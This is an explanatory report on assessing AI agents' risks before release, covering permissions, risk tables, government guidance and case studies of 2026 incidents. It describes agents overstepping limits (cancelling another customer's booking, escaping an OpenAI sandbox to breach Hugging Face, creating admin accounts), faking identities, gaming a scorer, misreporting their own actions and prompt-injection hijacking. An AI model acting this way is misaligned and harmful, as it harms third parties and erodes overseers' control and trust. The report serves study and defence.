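# Pre-deployment risk assessment for AI agents and its effect on incidents after release

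## What pre-deployment risk assessment is and what counts as an incident

Pre-deployment risk assessment for AI agents means describing, testing, estimating and judging an agent's risks before anyone puts it to use. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands), to take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Developers assess the agents they build, and organisations that adopt an agent can assess it again for their own purposes. Both hope this will make harmful or forbidden actions rarer after release. Whether it does is an empirical question, and depends a good deal on what people do with the findings.

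### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent carries out actions itself, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from five countries similarly distinguish generative AI, which makes content for people to use, from agentic AI, which connects to other software and can plan and act without waiting for a person. People can give an agent a loose goal, such as minimising a server's downtime, and some agents start other agents to handle parts of the job.

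The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. The model itself only produces text. When that text is a request to open a page or run a command, the harness executes it and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it. Permissions determine which requests can succeed. The same model poses a much larger risk with write access to a company's payments than with read access to one calendar, and the Australian Signals Directorate treats an agent's privileges as directly setting the level of risk. Its examples of overly broad permissions include a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

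In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported an example of what can go wrong. A man named Andrew was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Anthropic's Claude model, and asked it to book him a gym class. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, the agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved a class much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It removed another customer from the list, which he had not asked it to do. When he told it to undo this, it replied that it could not. A chatbot might have made an equally bad suggestion, but Andrew could have ignored it.

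An agent's errors do more harm partly because some are hard to reverse and partly because they accumulate. If each step an agent takes had a 1% chance of a harmful mistake (an invented figure) and mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in a 50-step task would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Real mistakes are probably not independent, since one tends to lead to others, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can chain tools in unforeseen sequences that turn a minor error into a major failure. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them. For now, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

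### The steps of an assessment and who takes them

An assessor first describes the agent's model, harness, tools and permissions, and the harm it could do with them. The assessor then contains the agent, usually in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is supposed to keep it from affecting anything outside. Next, the assessor tests what the agent can do, what it does without permission and whether outsiders can take it over, and uses the results to estimate how often failures will occur in real use. Someone then has to decide whether to release the agent and on what conditions. After release, someone has to check whether the estimate was right.

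*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a process that starts with broad questions about what could go wrong, how severe and likely it would be, and what is unacceptable. Assessors turn these questions into requirements they can measure against a threshold. They then run the agent repeatedly, with the model, prompt and tools held fixed, and use the failure rates to inform the decision. In the gym example, the worry is that the agent will interfere with a stranger's booking, so the requirement is that it never alters a record belonging to anyone but its user. A tester could build a mock booking system with the same flaw, run the request a few hundred times and count the runs in which the agent cancels somebody else's place.

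The developer and the adopting organisation can do different parts of a risk assessment. The developer can retrain the model and switch off its safeguards for a test. The adopting organisation usually can't, but it knows its own systems and which mistakes would harm it most. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives adopters a checklist that begins with a system for recording every reasoning step, tool call and observation, because without such records nobody can work out afterwards why an agent failed. The checklist also includes identifying the failures most likely in their field, since a coding agent's typical errors may differ from those of an agent that checks compliance with company policy.

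Outside evaluators bring some independence. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. The practices recommend that organisations have independent auditors and evaluators examine their controls and monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Governments also run their own testing institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Slides from the *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), held by NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), describe how CAISI builds tests for agent hijacking and red-teams US agent products, attacking them as an adversary would.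 Companies take part voluntarily, so the red-teaming covers only the products they agree to submit.

All of these assessors face a difficulty that older kinds of risk assessment largely avoid. Conventional risk management, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, requires a full list of what a new activity involves before anyone authorises it. Nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent, so many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. The usual solution is to restrict the agent's actions until a list becomes possible, but this works mostly for narrow, procedural tasks. The paper also suggests that the agent could submit its plans for approval as it works, but notes that nobody can penalise an AI or hold it answerable as they could an employee. *A Safety and Security Framework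 for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) found established best practices for assessing agents to be limited, and the Australian Signals Directorate still held in May 2026 that unpredictable behaviour makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment.

### Before which deployment?

The word "deployment" covers at least three situations. In internal use, the developer's own staff and systems run the agent. In a limited release, the developer gives it to selected customers or testers, and in a general release, anyone who signs up can use it. Most people take "pre-deployment" to mean "before the general release", and by then the developer may have been using the model internally for some time. An assessment timed for a public launch would have come too late for an incident in July 2026, when agents running on an internal OpenAI research model broke into part of the production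 infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026, *Deviant Machines*).

The October practices put the checkpoint earlier. According to the lawyers' account in National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they call for a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment begins, and for work to start only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs. In a statement quoted by The Vanguard USA, CISA aims the practices particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order requires US agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) "Pre-deployment" here describes agents that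 are already running and able to do damage, so an assessment is hard to interpret unless it specifies which use it precedes.

### Incidents, near misses and rates

An incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or crossed a boundary in the real world. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but that somebody stopped, or that did no harm. An agent that crosses a boundary without hurting anyone fits both definitions, and official definitions classify this case differently. According to the National Law Review, the October practices define a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or on human oversight. Under these practices, a near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such a breach. The OECD, by contrast, reserves "incident"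 for actual harm and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it, as the Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes.

The choice of definition affects the count, as tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in late July 2026 show. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents built on two leading models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, the agents invented identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. That case is a hazard under the OECD's wording but looks like a control incident under the American wording. The tests could also be counted as 19 events, one for each action, as 10, one for each run, or as a single badly contained set of tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid count each documented departure from a rule by one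 agent or one coordinated group as an incident, and find 18 across the cases they study. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI laboratories disclosed between July and October, and says the total is probably above 80 by his own tally. His company sells security products and he does not explain his method, so the larger figure deserves some caution.

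A count of incidents can't show whether agents are becoming safer, because use changes too. An incident rate divides incidents by a measure of use, such as tasks completed. If there were 20 incidents in 10 million tasks one year and 60 in 60 million the next, the count would triple but the rate would halve, from two per million to one. The tasks counted also have to represent the kind of use being assessed. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but 8% of a customer's tasks shouldn't be expected to end this way, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some of the providers' safeguards, as Eurasia Review stresses. Outside the laboratory, the incident count is also unreliable, because databases that rely on news reports capture only some incidents.

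### Three kinds of unauthorised access

Unauthorised access occurs when an agent enters a system, account or file that its operator or the owner did not permit it to enter. An agent's task may not authorise every use of a tool it has. Eurasia Review gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order. Access can also be unauthorised even if the password works or the software allows it. According to Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, the gym's software did not check whether a user had the right to cancel someone else's booking. The request went through, although neither the gym nor the other customer had agreed to it.

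In some cases the agent acts on its own initiative, taking a forbidden route to a legitimate goal, as in the gym case. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they cause reboots. The boundary of this category is a little blurred, since users' requests can push an agent towards forbidden actions. Andrew asked to move up the waiting list, but he did not ask for anybody to be removed, so the removal counts as the agent's own action.

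In agent hijacking, by contrast, an outsider makes the agent follow instructions hidden in material it reads. For example, a phishing email can get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker can then do whatever the agent can do. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

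A user may also direct the agent to attack. This user could be a criminal who subscribes to the service or a disgruntled employee. The same guidance describes an insider who asks a software-patching agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to the whole file system, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs, along with the evidence in them.

All of these can cause the same damage, but they call for different tests and remedies. Training an agent to respect the limits of its task may do little against a well-hidden injected instruction, and a filter for injected instructions will not catch an agent that oversteps unprompted. Statistics can also mix them up or omit some of them. The October practices count only uninstructed actions as control incidents, and they treat an action caused by an injected prompt as instructed by the attacker. The Mitiga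 executive objects in TechRadar that this leaves a blind spot for organisations that could become victims. The narrow definition makes sense for investigating whether an agent departed from its mandate, but less sense as a measure of overall safety, because hijackings could rise while the number of control incidents fell. NIST may fill some of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering new guidance with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

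### How a finding could lead to fewer incidents

An assessment lowers the number of incidents only if a finding leads someone to fix the agent, restrict its access or withhold it. If a tester had run Andrew's request in a mock gym beforehand and seen the agent cancel a stranger's place, any of these responses would have been possible. Fixing the agent might mean retraining the model or rewriting its instructions so that it stops cancelling other people's bookings. Restricting its access might mean letting it read the waiting list but not change it, or requiring Andrew's approval before each change. Withholding it means delaying its release or not releasing it at all. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* lists versions of these decisions at the end of its chain, including blocking deployment, reducing autonomy and rolling back a change.

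A rough formula makes the dependence plain. For any one fault in an agent:

incidents prevented = F × A × E × N

F is the probability that the assessment finds the fault, and A is the probability that someone acts on the finding. E is the share of the fault's incidents that the action stops, and N is the number of incidents the fault would otherwise have caused. With invented values of F = 0.8, A = 0.5, E = 0.5 and N = 100, the assessment prevents 20 incidents. Perfect testing (F = 1) would raise that only to 25. If nobody acts on the finding, A is zero and the assessment prevents no incidents, however good the tests were.

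Assessors mostly publish information about F. E is harder to know, because a fix that works in a sandbox may not work in the released product. N is harder still, because it refers to events that did not happen. Withholding an agent prevents all the incidents it would have caused, but it also prevents the agent's use, so there is no post-release incident rate to compare. The people who wanted the agent may also turn to another one that is no safer.

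Forecasting incidents accurately is therefore different from preventing them. A developer that predicts 40 incidents, releases the agent unchanged and then records 40 incidents has forecast them accurately without preventing any.

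## Describing the agent, its permissions and the harm it could do

Before testing an agent, an assessor needs to know what it can access and what it could do with that access. For example, a hypothetical coding agent might handle 200,000 tasks a month for a software company. A developer describes a bug or a new feature, and the agent edits the code in a repository (which stores a project's files and their history), installs packages (code that other people publish) and runs the tests. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that another developer reviews before it becomes part of the main code.

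### Listing what the agent can reach

The assessor lists the agent's tools, the data it can read and its credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give software access to a system. The coding agent has a shell, a package installer and a token that lets it write to the company's repositories. The list should also include the people who can influence the agent. Developers give it tasks, but customers write the bug reports it reads and strangers write the documentation for the packages it installs.

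The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A software agent that may search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but can't write to any, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. One that may browse the web and modify files, but needs a person's approval at each step, has little autonomy and a large action-space. The read-only agent can do little direct damage even if it goes badly wrong, while the safety of the other agent depends on how carefully someone reads its approval requests.

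The assessor also records which actions are reversible. This depends partly on what an action sets off. IMDA points out that an agent can easily reschedule a meeting it booked for the wrong day but can't take back an email to an outsider, and that a change that creates a contract or a sale may be hard to reverse. Most of the coding agent's bad edits are recoverable because the repository keeps old versions. If the agent posts a secret key on a public page, the company can replace the key but can't know who copied it.

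### From the list to a risk table

The assessor can draw failure scenarios from each entry on the list. A usable scenario states what starts the failure, which permission it needs and what harm follows. Threat modelling, the systematic search for ways an attacker could compromise a system, supplies some of these scenarios. IMDA recommends combining it with taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through every step of the agent's work. For the coding agent, a customer's bug report enters the model's context, may influence a shell command and can affect a public pull request. The assessor has to add the agent's own mistakes separately, because they can happen without an attacker.

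IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. For a busy agent it helps to split likelihood into exposure, the number of tasks in which a scenario could happen at all, and the chance that it happens in one of those tasks:

expected events a month = exposed tasks a month × chance per exposed task

A short table for the coding agent might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Scenario | Permission it needs | Exposed tasks a month | Chance per exposed task | Expected events a month | Severity |
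|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overwrites a colleague's work while tidying up | Write to any branch of a repository | 200,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 4 | Low: the history restores it |
| The agent installs a malicious package with a familiar-looking name, which copies its credentials | Install public packages | 40,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | High: the company can replace the keys but not recover stolen data |
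| The agent installs a package with a known security flaw, which reaches the finished product | Install public packages | 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 40 | Medium: developers can remove it once they notice |
| Instructions hidden in a bug report make the agent put a secret key in a public pull request | Open public pull requests | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | High: nobody can recall the key |
| The agent finds a deployment key on a shared build server and changes the live database | Use the build server's credentials | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | Very high: customers may lose data for good |

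Severity needs its own column because ranking by expected events would put flawed packages far ahead of everything else and the database scenario last. On these figures, that scenario would occur less than twice a year, but it could still matter most.

If the company removes the agent's ability to install packages, exposure in both package scenarios falls to zero, which eliminates 42 of the roughly 48 expected events. The assessor also no longer needs the chance per task for either scenario, and those are the hardest numbers in the table to estimate. However, developers must then install the packages themselves for 40,000 tasks a month. A list of approved packages would create less work for them, but it would only reduce the risk in the two scenarios, since an approved package can turn out to have a flaw.

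Taking away a permission works only if no other tool provides the same ability. The coding agent still has a shell, so it could download a package's code with a general-purpose command unless the company also restricts the agent's network access. An instruction in the prompt not to install packages might lower the chance of harm, but it would leave exposure at 40,000. IMDA therefore prefers to block a tool with access controls rather than ask the model in a prompt not to use it.

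### What the joint guidance recommends before deployment

CISA (2026) announced the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on 1 May 2026 as joint work by the two agencies, the NSA and the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sorts the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, or when someone steals its identity.
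- Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation sets the system up, for example if the software checks permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks include an agent reaching its goal by an unintended route, concealing what it has done or following a malicious instruction.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools, as when one agent invents a fact and the next ones treat it as true.
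- Accountability risks arise when several agents handle a payment and nobody can work out afterwards which of them made the mistake.

These categories overlap. The agencies place the patching agent that deletes firewall logs under behaviour, although it is equally a case of excessive privilege. An assessor can use the categories to help find scenarios, but would struggle to sort each scenario into exactly one.

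The agencies' main recommendation is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. They say each agent should have its own identity instead of sharing keys with others, its credentials should expire when the job is complete, and it should never be able to change its own privileges. For the coding agent, this would mean replacing the permanent token for all repositories with one that works for a single repository until the task ends. The agencies present least privilege as established security practice and cite no measurements of how much it helps with agents.

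They also recommend threat modelling before deployment and a gradual rollout, starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. The organisation then widens the agent's access and autonomy in phases, evaluating the agent continuously to decide when to extend or reduce them. The coding agent might begin by suggesting changes that a developer types in, later write to its own branch, and only then install packages. An organisation should also consider whether it needs an agent at all, since it could simplify or drop a tedious process instead.

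Until standards and evaluation methods mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. If unexpected behaviour is likely, a risk table leaves out some scenarios, which limits how far it can be trusted, and assessors cannot assign probabilities to scenarios they have not listed. Removing a permission also blocks the unlisted scenarios that depend on it.

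The guidance is weaker on how to compare risks. Its advice to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility appears among the measures for operating agents, but an organisation would need it before granting any permissions. The guidance also provides no scale or threshold, so two companies could both follow it and give the same coding agent quite different access.

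### Where other procedures disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over which tasks agents should be allowed to do. The joint guidance restricts them to low-risk, non-sensitive work. IMDA's approach is to weigh the risks of each use against its benefits, limit the agent, and let the organisation judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. One of its case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Payroll is sensitive and high-stakes, so Terminal 3 keeps salaries and bank details in protected hardware that the agent can't read, and a human resources director sets a ceiling on the bank transfer before each run. Read literally, the joint guidance rules this task out however good the controls are, while IMDA's approach takes them into account. IMDA's position seems more practical for companies that are going to automate such work anyway, but it relies on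 the controls working as their designers claim, and the case study doesn't include an independent test of them.

The procedures also differ in how they use likelihood. IMDA lists factors that raise it, including autonomy, complex tasks, contact with outside systems and reliance on a vendor's agent that the organisation can't fully inspect. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA also describes, left likelihood out when it assessed an agent for internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and production deployments.

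Leaving likelihood out is defensible before release, when any figure may be little more than a guess. But it hides how failures add up as an agent handles more tasks. In a filing to NIST, researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent with 200,000 tasks a month would fail 200 times a month at the lower figure and twice at the higher one. Even if each failure is reversible, someone has to find and reverse it.

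OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks, starts from known types of failure rather than a particular agent's permissions. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced ten categories and illustrated most of them with an incident. The supply-chain category would lead an assessor to the coding agent's malicious package. The memory-poisoning category suggests a scenario missing from the table above, in which an attacker plants a false note in the agent's saved memory and affects tasks weeks later. OWASP (2025) presented the main threats as ways for attackers to subvert agents, though the list also covers cascading failures and "rogue" agents that act on their own initiative. According to security vendor Aikido's summary, *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, the list adds a principle of "least agency",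 under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. This complements least privilege, because an agent with few permissions can still use them too freely.

NIST was still gathering views on AI agent security in the first half of 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises its request for information, which covered threats, security practices, assessment methods, and ways to limit and monitor the environments where agents run. The request drew more than 80 substantive comments, and the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new one. Its scope included both attacks and uncompromised models that damage a system by gaming their instructions or pursuing the wrong objective.

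These security-led approaches can miss harms that involve no breach. IMDA's list of outcomes includes mistaken actions, such as booking a medical appointment on the wrong date, and biased ones, such as selecting suppliers unfairly. A purchasing agent that always favours one supplier may stay within its permissions and damage no system. An assessment based on IMDA's list would cover this favouritism, but it doesn't fit well under the threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability that NIST's request concerned. An assessor could reasonably use IMDA's factors to describe the agent, then use OWASP's categories to look for attacks they hadn't thought of.

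### How the description goes wrong

One common mistake is to assess the model without its harness. A test of the model alone would give the same result for two products that use the same model, even if their harnesses allow different actions. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use, can read files without approval, while a developer's approval to edit files lasts for one session and approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command. A developer might approve a command that fetches documentation, and a later command could begin in the same way but then write an unexpected file. CodeBuddy monitors commands and can require fresh approval for the second one, but another harness might let it run.

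Assessors can also overlook shared services and inherited credentials. The deployment key on the build server opens the live database, which the coding agent's own token doesn't, so a list that stops at the token would omit the worst scenario in the table. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which a company connects a third-party scheduling component to its customer support agent without reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component, uses permissions that the system granted at start-up, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The rule helps less when the user is an administrator, since the agent may then inherit access to almost everything.

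Connections between products create a similar gap. The pharmaceutical company MSD found that vendors may have tested their agents thoroughly within their own software but not across several platforms. MSD therefore confines these agents to the vendor's own product by default.

A description also goes out of date when the agent gains a tool. Suppose the company adds web search to the coding agent, which then reads outsiders' text in 120,000 tasks a month instead of 20,000. If the chance of a leak per task stayed the same, leaked keys would rise from two a month to 12, even though the model hadn't changed. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, controlled this kind of change when it introduced coding assistants in October 2025. It first limited the assistants to its own staff and lower-risk systems, and barred them from using servers built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard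 way of connecting agents to outside tools. During that phase, it set up logging, a list of permitted servers and a sandbox for the wider rollout, and had testers attack the new controls.

IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance which changes trigger a new review, including model updates, modified tools, odd behaviour and a shift in what the business uses the agent for. It suggests a light review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and a full one for changes to the model or the agent's autonomy. The two kinds of change may be hard to separate, because IMDA also says that an agent's autonomy depends largely on its instructions. Changing the coding agent's prompt from "propose a fix" to "get the tests passing" is a small edit, but it leaves the agent to decide much more for itself.

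## Keeping the tests from causing incidents

After listing possible failures, an assessor tests which of them the agent produces. These tests can themselves do harm, because testing whether a model can break into computers requires giving it something to break into. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026).

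### Why developers switch the safeguards off

A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do when it tries. The safeguards on a released model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, would distort the result. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards blocked 90 of them. It might then solve only six, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the model was weak at hacking. That mistake would matter if someone got around the safeguards or stole the model.

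OpenAI turns off its filters when it runs ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI says in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it uses results from such tests to measure a model's underlying abilities and design suitable safeguards before release.

Without those safeguards, the sandbox has to prevent nearly all the harm. In a hypothetical evaluation of 20,000 runs, an agent that tries to leave the sandbox 1% of the time would make 200 attempts. If production safeguards stopped 99% of these attempts and the sandbox stopped 99.9% of the rest, the expected number of escapes would be 200 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.002. With the safeguards off, it would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, a hundred times higher. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats every attempt as separate. If agents can share what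 they find, one successful escape may let all of them out.

### What a sandbox consists of

Someone testing the coding agent from the risk table could run it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester deletes afterwards, and give it a copy of a repository to work on. This isolated execution confines any damage to the virtual machine and the copy. Network limits stop the agent from contacting systems the task doesn't require. The tester also creates separate credentials for each run, so that a stolen token gives access to nothing valuable. Logs record the agent's actions in a place the agent can't alter. Someone also needs the means and authority to stop the run, and any others like it, immediately.

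A realistic test usually needs some connections, though. The coding agent installs packages, and a tester who cuts it off completely can't examine that part of its work. One compromise is to supply packages through an internal service, so the agent never contacts the public internet directly. OpenAI used this arrangement, which leaves many agents connected to the same service.

### The warning signs at OpenAI

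OpenAI's agents began misusing the package service during training, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to get internet access through the package service and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. From 13 May, more agents found these notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

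A more serious sign came during ExploitGym itself, when agents gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' activity continued until it made the service unavailable late on 4 July.

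Responders discovered the takeover on 5 July. Over two days they took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and stopped giving new runs a shared credential. They also reported a flaw to the software's maker. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the message board and its significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

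In the formula for incidents prevented (F × A × E × N), the failure was in A, the chance that someone acts on a finding, and E, the share of incidents that the action stops. OpenAI had found the fault, so F was not the problem. A was close to zero on 27 June, when staff investigated but let the run continue. They did act on 5 and 6 July, but they fixed only particular weaknesses and the agents soon found another, so E was small.

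### The breach and its discovery

On 8 July, the day after the restart, agents reached the internet through the package service again and set up a new message board. Some inferred that Hugging Face might store material related to their tasks, and they found login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production server workers and download four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

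Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for a smaller share while running with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach largely because its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to check whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the attack on its own infrastructure. This attack had not contributed to the Hugging Face breach, but while investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation.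 OpenAI then blocked the evaluation, and it made the incident public on 21 July.

An organisation can't stop a model quickly unless it knows everywhere the model is running. In this case, stopping the agents took longer than stopping the test. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use.

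OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment, moved the runs into more strongly isolated virtual machines and at first blocked all their outbound network access. Its new design assumes that agents may compromise any single run, service or machine, so it relies on several independent controls. OpenAI also plans to monitor models' written reasoning more closely, change their training and centralise its incident response. It acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Its later replays suggest that its production safeguards, which were not in use during the evaluation, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

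### Unsolvable tasks and shared discoveries

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the evaluation and meant to isolate them from one another. It invited three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents often delegated parts of theirs. By pooling their results, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

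Unsolvable tasks were a major cause of this. According to OpenAI, no model has ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. These are 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On these figures, a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do.

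An evaluator could reduce this pressure by removing tasks that can't be solved, or by letting an agent report that a task is impossible and end the run. Removing every task that no model has solved would go too far, because some may only be very hard, and those would reveal a more capable model. The evaluator would have to check each task by hand, which might be slow. ExploitGym's creators had warned that a fraction of the tasks might be impossible.

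Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had sometimes earned credit for completing tasks by forbidden means. In one of the training runs it examined, agents probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as the run went on. Some of the model's training took place while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so a containment failure in May might have made the same model harder to contain in July.

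The two investigations differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly sought information about how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They didn't rely on it, because they had wrongly inferred that the scorer would check how they got each answer. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the solutions off Hugging Face might not have prevented the attack.

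This second account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the detailed account of what staff saw in May and June, and why they let the run continue, comes from OpenAI. They also did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes.

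The agents' own records also need checking. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small misrepresentations of the agent's actions. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two statements may concern different records, but they are a good reason to keep a separate log outside the agent's environment.

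### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's agents had to overcome a network barrier, but Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet by mistake. According to the Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar, this happened because Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other. The models' instructions described the environment as an offline simulation. Telling an agent to attack only simulated targets offers little protection if the agent is also told, falsely, that everything within reach is simulated.

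The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately allowed internet access to see the agents' maximum capabilities. According to Eurasia Review, the institute reported on 4 August that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. The agents used their permitted connection for things their task did not authorise, rather than escaping from an offline sandbox. Tighter network limits could have blocked those actions, but would also have changed what the institute was measuring.

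Outside testing companies can introduce weaknesses. An article from Sibenco traces the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and a second one at OpenAI, to the test environment of a single company, Irregular. An outside tester may bring expertise and independence, but if several developers use the same one, a single error could expose all of them. The developer and the tester can also misunderstand what the other has secured, as in Anthropic's case.

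The delays in finding and reporting these events are at least as troubling as the breaches. The Mitiga executive reports in TechRadar that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July and that nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. The executive estimates that about half the incidents he examined reached an outside party. The people affected can't change their passwords or check their records if they don't know about an incident. A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

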